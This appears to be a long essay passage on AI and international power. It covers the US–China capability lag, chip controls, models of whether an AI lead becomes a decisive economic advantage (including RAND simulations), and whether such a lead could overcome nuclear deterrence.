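The usual way to measure a national lag is to find when the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best. If the leader reached that level in March and the rival reached it in September, the lag is six months. Converting a gap in points to months requires knowing the leader's rate of progress. The top score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a rival 7 points behind would be about six months behind.

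Many comparisons use open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, because the best of these come from Chinese companies and anyone can test them. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first at 53. SiliconANGLE reported later that month that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new open-weight model, just ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. The gap of about 7 points grew to about 12 when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised the top score to 58 in the same month.

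These points are on a different scale from Epoch's, so they can't be converted into months at Epoch's rate. They do show how much the measured lead depends on the week it is measured. They also leave out unreleased models. Counting them would make the American lead larger if American companies hold back more, and smaller if Chinese companies do. A general score may also hide a large gap in one field, such as cyber operations, that matters more to a rival than the average.

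Computing power is the other obvious measure. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) dedicated to AI. Running the best reasoning models of early 2026, these chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. But this estimate covers only one country, so it doesn't show the size of any lead, and the paper leaves open whether computing power will decide national strength. Pruet and colleagues think that so far either AI is not capable enough or nobody has found the right way to use so much output to change the foundations of national power.

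Chips would matter more if AI took over AI research, because a country's chip supply would limit how many AI systems it could run to do that research. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve the American advantage in chips. The restrictions leave Chinese companies with fewer, older, or domestically made chips.

Rendall and colleagues note, however, that the US government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States is not wholly committed to a race either. The United States also depends on a chip supply it doesn't fully control, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

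Pavel and colleagues doubted in 2023 that controls on hardware would be enough, because AI seemed to lack the obvious inputs that make nuclear technology easier to control. The June order suggests that they underestimated one chokepoint, the developer. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a government can control access to it through the developer. The government can no longer do so once the developer publishes the model's files.

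### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing the United States to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously speak in public as if they were in such a race. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in making the threat look large.

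China's published plans mostly fit this view. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council focused on getting AI into industry, science and public services, and set targets for how widely people should use it by 2027 and 2030. Experts consulted by Pavel and colleagues had also expected China to do better at integrating AI into its economy and weapons than at making breakthroughs. China's best-known AI companies also publish many of their models, which doesn't fit well with seeking a monopoly, although it makes sense for companies that are behind and want users.

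Some evidence points the other way. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Neither shows a crash programme, since many countries aim to lead in innovation and talking about superintelligence takes little commitment.

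Public statements can't settle the question, because a government with a secret project might say exactly the same things as one without. Chips are a better clue, because a secret project would need a large part of China's limited supply of the best ones, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage. On the public evidence, China seems to want to keep up and to use AI widely, and the case that it is racing to superintelligence is weak. That could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

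### Why a rival may ignore who owns the model

American officials give China reasons to believe this. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who runs American intelligence, as saying "The risk of not being first is high." He has also called superintelligence a national security issue and rejected a pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An official in Beijing who reads this knows Clayton's position, and knows that the National Security Agency reportedly had access to Mythos.

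The same official could find evidence that the companies are independent. Anthropic refused the military's terms and publicly disagreed with the June order. But private ownership is not very reassuring. Patell and Guest observe that defence contractors build many of the government's military systems, and they add that the government and the AI companies may grow closer.

A rival also has to plan for what the American government could do later. Suppose Chinese planners think there is only a one in five chance that the government would take control of a company's decisive system. If they assume the company will stay independent and are wrong, they may not find out until the system is in military use, when it is too late to respond. Many governments would rather risk spending money on defences they don't need, or making an enemy more suspicious. The 90 minutes that Anthropic had to comply in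 June also give them little reason to expect a warning.

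## Would a sudden lead last?

A rival that gets no warning of a breakthrough could still recover if the lead faded quickly enough. Technological leads usually fade, because copying a discovery is easier than making one. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), gives the example of China and Japan, which grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology.

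AI spreads in similar ways. Davidson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying, and improving on, training techniques from American companies. He thinks OpenAI made o1, an early reasoning model, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when it used more computing power to answer. A rival can also buy ordinary access to a model and train its own model on the answers. Spies or hackers might steal the leader's model files, and a rival with enough chips could then run the leader's current system without doing the research.

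Rivals may also make the same discovery themselves. GPT-6 Astra came five months after Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that a second company may reach a capability soon after the first, at least when both have plenty of chips. Latecomers also need less computing power if they know the newer methods. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year, a project that starts two years later needs about a sixth as much.

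Investment could flow to other countries too, because AI needs workers, factories and raw materials to make physical goods, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies compete to sell this service, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

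### Staying ahead by keeping secrets

A leader could try to stop all this by keeping its discoveries secret. Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in the 2019 AI Impacts essay that compared a gradual takeoff to a faster Industrial Revolution. He answers the common objection that one project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined by arguing that it wouldn't, as long as its competitors also keep secrets from one another.

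Suppose ten projects can all use the same 1,000 published ideas. The leader also has 100 secret ideas, and each of the others has 50. The other nine have 450 secret ideas between them, but they don't share them, so each can use only 1,050 ideas while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the leader's collection also grows fastest.

England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak much less than an entire economy. He also expects leaks and spying to continue at roughly today's pace even if research becomes ten to a hundred times faster, since the people and institutions would still be human. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a gradual takeoff would leave a single project able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

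This argument confuses a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as Kokotajlo later acknowledged. If a rival is 100 ideas behind and finds 50 a year, it needs two years to get to where the leader is now. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival needs about ten weeks. Kokotajlo had argued that a shorter lead is enough to dominate others when progress is faster, but if leads shrink by the same factor, the leader is no better off than before.

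The mistake matters less if the speed-up comes from the leader's own secret AI. The rival then works at its old pace until it builds something similar, so its lag in months doesn't shrink, and the capability gap grows as it did in the earlier examples with a three-month lag. A lot therefore depends on how much of the acceleration the rival shares.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same. But after AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on the next batch. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates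 this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ sets the speed. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it is three times as large by the time it has doubled, and five times as large by the time it has quadrupled. The equation reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can only hold for a while. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

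Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with each other, they would act as the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly raise the American share above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a comparable rise, an eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

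No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers all over the world. Davidson considers a case in which the United States produces more than half of world output and then stops trading, and every country's output falls by two-thirds. The United States would still produce more than half of the total and could still outgrow the others. If growth were fast enough, it might make up the loss within weeks.

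Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. To prevent it, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad, and he doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He says his conclusions are tentative and that he is least sure about copying.

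A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay dominant even after others had copied all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

### Can copying keep up?

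Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (Davidson, 2025), Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about rivals copying the leader's technology. Kokotajlo argued that engineers who take apart a foreign product need months to learn how to make it. If the leader is progressing a hundred times faster than normal, the product will be obsolete before they finish. He also expected spying to get harder once AI systems did the secret work, because few people would have secrets to give away.

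Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo had been imagining rivals without comparable AI. Davidson accepted that if the software explosion were very fast, a rival relying on AI six months behind the frontier might copy too slowly to catch up.

Software progress has to level off eventually, and the rival's AI would then become about as good as the leader's. Whether the lead lasts would then depend on how many factories and robots the leader had built. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a six-month lead would let the leader expand its stock by only about 40%. He also calculates that a company starting with $1 trillion of capital would have to double it every month to overtake the $400 trillion in the rest of the world within nine months.

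Kokotajlo expects much faster growth in factories and robots. Davidson later found such growth more plausible, because the company would be using AI from the end of the software explosion rather than the first AGI, but he still bet against a company achieving it. Suppliers could also be an obstacle. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the rival instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent negotiator would overcome this, perhaps by buying ASML or hiring away its staff.

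### RAND's model of a growing gap

These arguments depend on whether a lead reinforces itself faster than it erodes. Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model of this for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He calls an economic advantage decisive if it reinforces itself, so the lead can start small, but a large lead that is shrinking doesn't count.

The model has two blocs and follows the gaps between them in technology ($x$), deployment ($z$) and hardware ($h$). Technology is how good a bloc's AI is, and deployment is how much of its economy's work the AI does. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. A dot means the rate of change per year:

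$$\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

$$\dot{z} = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

$$\dot{h} = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$$

$\lambda$ and $\beta$ mean different things here than in the equations for AI research. The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ are the leader's temporary head start. Each $\lambda$ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative value means that the gap closes as rivals copy the leader and catch up, and at $-0.14$ it halves in about five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ means that better AI helps build better AI, as in an intelligence explosion.

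The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely ($\beta$), and better AI is worth using more widely ($\rho$). A larger income gap ($y$) lets the leader buy more hardware ($\mu$). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, $\tau$ narrows it, because the leader lacks the chips, data centres or power to run all the AI it wants to use.

Sytsma considers four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and whether investment responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful, investment is fast and $y = x + z$. Once the head start is over, and if AI doesn't improve itself, the gap grows when

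$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

In words, the lead grows if the two links between technology and deployment, multiplied together, are stronger than the two decay rates multiplied together.

Sytsma assigns numbers to several scenarios. In the "development flywheel", both links are 0.9 and both gaps decay at 0.2 a year. Since $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ is far larger than $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, the lead grows, even though each gap would close quickly by itself. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls, the links are 0.05 and 0.1, and both gaps decay at 0.25 a year. Since $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ is smaller than $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, the lead fades.

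If investment is slow but hardware is still plentiful, the condition stays the same, but the income gap opens more slowly because the factories and equipment needed to take full advantage of better AI take time to build. If capital earns 30% of income, as is usually assumed, the income gap is $0.3k + 0.7(x + z)$, where $k$ is the capital gap, which catches up gradually.

If hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the leader can't deploy more AI than its hardware allows, so $h$ replaces $z$ in the income gap. The lead now grows through reinvestment: income buys hardware, hardware runs more AI, and the experience improves the technology. The condition becomes

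$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

The flywheel also passes this test (0.09 against 0.02), but its lead grows much more slowly. By these equations, the combined gap doubles about once a year with plentiful hardware and every four and a half years with scarce hardware. A third future, the "stable gap", would diverge if hardware were plentiful (0.08 against 0.0225) but not if it were scarce (0.01 against 0.015). A chip shortage could therefore keep a rival from falling further and further behind.

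When hardware is scarce and investment is slow, the condition is more complicated because past income affects each bloc's current capital. The same loop of income, hardware, deployment and technology can still widen the gap.

In the model, if a rival facing the flywheel with plentiful hardware stole enough to halve its gaps in both technology and deployment, it would be back where it started about a year later, because the gaps double in about that time. A steady leak would help the rival more, because it makes $\lambda_x$ more negative and can stop the lead from growing at all.

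### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading, and half the runs had fast investment. Sytsma also counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the rival's, which he calls a DEA-100. A leader that started level with its rival would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach that ratio. If it then spent 10% of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the rival's entire output each year.

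| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but to less than 100 times | Gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
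| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start lasted. In runs where the gap grew, a longer head start mainly made it larger by the end. In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the rival's, a less dramatic lead than the group's label suggests.

The gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of these, AI improved itself ($\lambda_x > 0$). Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in another 80, and the flywheel alone produced it in two. The flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage as deployment grows, and reinvestment then becomes the main driver. Runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer.

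Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. That is true of the model, but extreme dominance was rare without an explosion. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from $-0.3$ to 0.5, so about 2,500 runs should have had self-improving AI. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the threshold, compared with about 5% of the others.

### When the rival intervenes

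Sytsma then took the runs in which the gap reached 100 times and let the rival intervene once the leader's income was five times the rival's. Under "full-stack denial", the rival restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows both research and deployment. Under "ecosystem containment", the rival tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. The table shows the share of these runs in which the gap no longer reached 100 times by year 20.

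| Policy | Strength | AI improves itself | AI does not improve itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it still delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. With self-improving AI, strong denial prevented the gap about a quarter of the time if the rival acted early, but that share fell quickly as the rival waited longer.

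Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, whether or not AI improves itself. The evidence is more mixed in the runs where AI doesn't improve itself. In those runs, weak and medium denial became less effective as the rival waited, but the success rate of strong denial changed little across the early starting points. Strength also mattered a great deal, since strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial once the leader's income was five times the rival's. The percentages for these runs come from only about 80 cases.

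The poor results against self-improving AI depend heavily on how much Sytsma assumed a policy could do. Even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by just 0.06, while its values in the simulations go up to 0.5, so in most runs AI keeps improving itself. Containment doesn't change $\lambda_x$. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do much better in the same model.

It is also unclear how a rival would carry out full-stack denial. To restrict the leader's chips, it would need some control over their supply. Today's main chip controls work the other way round, with the United States restricting sales to China. The model leaves out any downside of the policy for the rival and any retaliation by the leader.

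### Why these shares are not probabilities

The gap grew in almost four-fifths of the runs, but that share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose and is not the probability that a real lead would grow. If he had drawn $\lambda_x$ from $-0.5$ to 0.3, AI would have improved itself in 37.5% of runs instead of 62.5%, and the gap would have grown less often. He also drew each parameter independently, although they may be related. For example, a leader that keeps its research secret might also be slower to use its AI throughout the economy.

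Sytsma based some of the ranges on evidence. He used the spread of smartphones to estimate how fast a deployment gap closes, and construction times for chip factories and data centres to estimate how fast a hardware gap closes. For $\beta$ and $\rho$, the two links that drive the flywheel, he had no data and allowed any value from 0 to 1.

The upper limit on $\lambda_x$ comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much AI could speed up software research. Sytsma assumed that AI would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would improve the technology in his model, and that the rival could not copy a quarter of the speed-up. The last assumption largely fixes in advance how much the rival can copy. The calculation also gives the speed at which a gap would widen, whereas $\lambda_x$ in the model multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's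 technology is about 2.7 times as good as the rival's.

The model's catch-up rates also stay constant, however large the gap becomes. In reality, a rival that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catch-up got stronger as the gap widened, a lead that grows without limit in the model might settle at a very large but finite size. The model does not include sudden breakthroughs, which could help either side.

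The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and does what its operators want. If some work still needed people, extra AI would add less to output, and the income gap might open more slowly. If the leader lost control of its AI, its economic advantage might be worth nothing to it. The model also leaves out war and alliances, so the rival cannot bomb data centres, and weaker states cannot pool their chips and research. Sytsma leaves open whether even a hundredfold lead in income would let the leader make its rival obey.

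## Could a lead in AI overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent?

The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic output but little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The economic ratio is ten times the ratio counted as extreme in Sytsma's model.

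The political scientist James Fearon explains North Korea's position in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces compared with its enemy's. A conflict between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one, and a government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk.

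A lead in AI is decisive against a nuclear power only if the leader can stop its rival from credibly threatening nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider whether deterrence survives more important than which country builds AGI first. The winner of the race wouldn't rule the world if its rivals could still deter it, but if deterrence failed, it could soon be the only nuclear-armed state, free to demand tribute or annex territory.

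### What would a disarming strike need?

An attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, is a counterforce strike. Strategists call one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate a "splendid first strike". Pimpale lists what the attacker would have to do, all in one operation:

- find and destroy the submarines that carry nuclear missiles
- find and destroy missile launchers that move by road
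- destroy missiles in hardened silos, which have known positions but need almost a direct hit
- prevent launch on warning, in which a state fires back on the evidence of its sensors before any warhead has landed
- intercept the missiles that survive.

He adds that leaders would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

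Submarines are probably the hardest target. Winter-Levy points out that the ocean is vast, that seawater blocks radar, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could make a first strike fail. An attack on the rival's command networks might delay retaliation without preventing it. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

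The difficulty of an attack also depends on how alert the rival is. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that in peacetime most nuclear weapons sit at known bases, including those on Russia's and China's mobile launchers, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea. In a crisis, the launchers disperse and more submarines go on patrol. A surprise attack in peacetime is therefore the easiest technically but the hardest for a government to justify.

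### An example with 600 warheads

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of them, leaving 30, and missile defences then stop 90% of those. On average, three get through. If each of the 30 has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the probability that at least one arrives is

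$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

So an attacker whose first strike and missile defence both work very well could still be almost certain to suffer a nuclear explosion at home. To bring the risk below 1%, the defences would need about a 99.97% chance of stopping each of the 30 warheads. The example assumes that China could launch every surviving warhead, which is generous to China.

In practice, failures would be correlated, which makes a complete success more likely but a failure much worse. The warheads on one submarine survive or sink together, and a single software fault could disable an entire missile defence. In an extreme case, the defence works perfectly nine times out of ten and otherwise fails completely. The average number of warheads that arrive is still three, but there is a 90% chance that none arrive and a 10% chance that all 30 do.

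They also make the odds harder to estimate, because testing one interceptor many times may not reveal a flaw in the system that controls all the interceptors. A rival can make its own losses less correlated by keeping several kinds of weapon, because a method that finds every submarine won't necessarily find every launcher.

Russia has a much larger arsenal. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) reports a US Strategic Command figure of 4,600 Russian nuclear weapons, including 2,600 strategic weapons, which are roughly those built for long-range attack. If the same percentages applied to the strategic weapons alone, 130 would survive and 13 would get through.

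Whether an attacker would accept such losses is a political question, and Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about it. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An author's comment below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that an attacker that cares less about its own civilians needs a smaller lead before it is willing to strike.

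### Could AI make the strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike infeasible. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the leader has to spend ten dollars on defence for every dollar the rival spends on missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the leader would need to spend only ten cents.

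He expects savings on this scale because much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from office work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. With cheaper equipment, the leader could afford large networks of satellites to look for submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

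In the longer essay, Pimpale raises the number in orbit to about 100,000. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop a disarming capability in two to five years, without necessarily having superintelligence. He also estimates that only the United States and China could plausibly try. The United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. About ten of the 30 surviving warheads in the example would get past them, even if decoys fooled none of the interceptors.

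The cost figures don't fully support the argument. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in costs by the mid-2030s, but cutting an interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could regain the advantage by adding decoys, which are cheaper than either. The company accounts suggest an even smaller fall. If AI made all research, administration and sales free, 31% to 51% of the two companies' costs would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings from the office work involved in production, cheaper components and the extra paperwork in defence contracts. These savings could be large, but the accounts don't show how large.

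The ratio also depends on the rival's costs staying high. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If Chinese engineers had AI seven months behind America's, their missiles and decoys would probably get cheaper too.

Orbital interceptors are a particularly expensive form of defence because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together, or fewer of the faster modern missiles. That capacity would be far too small to stop an intact Russian arsenal, but it might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike. The essay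 therefore finds a combination of strike and defence more plausible than either alone.

### Countermeasures and the lack of a rehearsal

Fearon replies to arguments like Pimpale's that the rival will adapt, and that many of its options need no advanced AI. The rival can move its launchers more often, build decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks, and develop ways to deliver warheads that a missile shield doesn't cover. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention measures as simple as covering roads with netting. They also cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Pimpale agrees that maintaining a deterrent is easier than overcoming one, but he expects the leader to use its better AI to find ways around each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce new ones.

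A disarming strike has to work the first time, whereas engineers can run an air-traffic system, watch it fail and fix it. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. If an operation needed 1,000 steps to succeed, and each had a 99.9% chance, it would work only about 37% of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker could only guess by how much. It could simulate the strike, but the simulation would rely on guesses about what the rival keeps most secret.

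AI has made sudden progress on some problems that looked decades from a solution. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a competition to predict protein structures, in which accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, nobody would have matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known structures, and scientists could check its answers by experiment. No navy has comparable data on enemy submarines using countermeasures it hasn't seen yet. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

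Building the hardware also takes time. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that optimistic and notes that even three years would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the project. Winter-Levy writes that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

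Finally, a leader would have to order the strike. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that no decoy had fooled the system, and then launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Better AI wouldn't easily remove the president's doubt, because the doubt is about whether to trust the AI.

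A leader's doubt about whether it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent is less of an obstacle if it only wants to threaten. Pimpale considers a leader that builds its forces openly and tells the rival that resistance is hopeless. The rival can't test the claim either, so it might give in. But open preparations would give the rival years to respond, and it might reasonably conclude that the leader was just as afraid of testing the claim.

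### Does a sudden jump change the answer?

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives faster than the rival can adapt, the rival goes through a period of vulnerability. Something similar happened in the Cold War. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from about the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

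Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment to explore a more extreme case, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and sensing science would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected by the time that submarine retires. Faster research on hiding submarines would offset some of the effect.

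A sudden jump in AI would help most with analysing data that the leader already collects. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, so better AI might find mobile launchers without any new satellites. The rival might not notice this, whereas it would notice thousands of interceptors going into orbit. Even after locating more of the rival's weapons, the leader would still need enough missiles to hit them and enough interceptors to stop the rest. Winter-Levy also expects military testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to delay the leader's use of the new AI, although he calls the length of the delay unknowable.

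*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that an AI lead would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to repair weaknesses. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its position will eventually erode. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. On this view, a deterrent mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can improve its AI in the meantime.

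### Ways around the deterrent

The leader might be able to overcome a rival's deterrent without a nuclear strike. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND warned in 2025 of the "sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons". The Modern War Institute describes such a weapon as one that could get past cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and outperform anything the enemy has. Fearon expects production and training to delay its use, as they do with other new weapons. Even if the weapon won every battle, a rival that still had its nuclear weapons could destroy the winner's cities. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the weapon would have to disarm the rival or do harm that the rival could not credibly answer with nuclear weapons.

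Cyber operations might disable a rival's nuclear deterrent or get around it. Fearon expects a cyberattack on nuclear command systems to have only temporary effects, so the leader would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government. The leader also could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war. Cyberattacks on power grids and banks could be part of what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls subnuclear dominance. The rival can threaten nuclear retaliation for a catastrophic attack, but the threat is much less convincing if the damage builds slowly and nobody can prove who caused it.

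Economic power has a poor record of coercing nuclear states quickly. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Winter-Levy sees clear limits on American influence over issues Russia cares about. Economic power may work better over decades. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points to the Soviet Union, which had a huge arsenal but collapsed partly under the cost of an arms race with a richer rival. A nuclear deterrent can't stop a state from falling behind economically, but the Soviet collapse is a single case with several causes, so it is weak evidence that a leader in AI could bring about another.

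A deterrent also protects little beyond a state's most important interests. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction over Ukraine. A state leading in AI might win wars in third countries one after another. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

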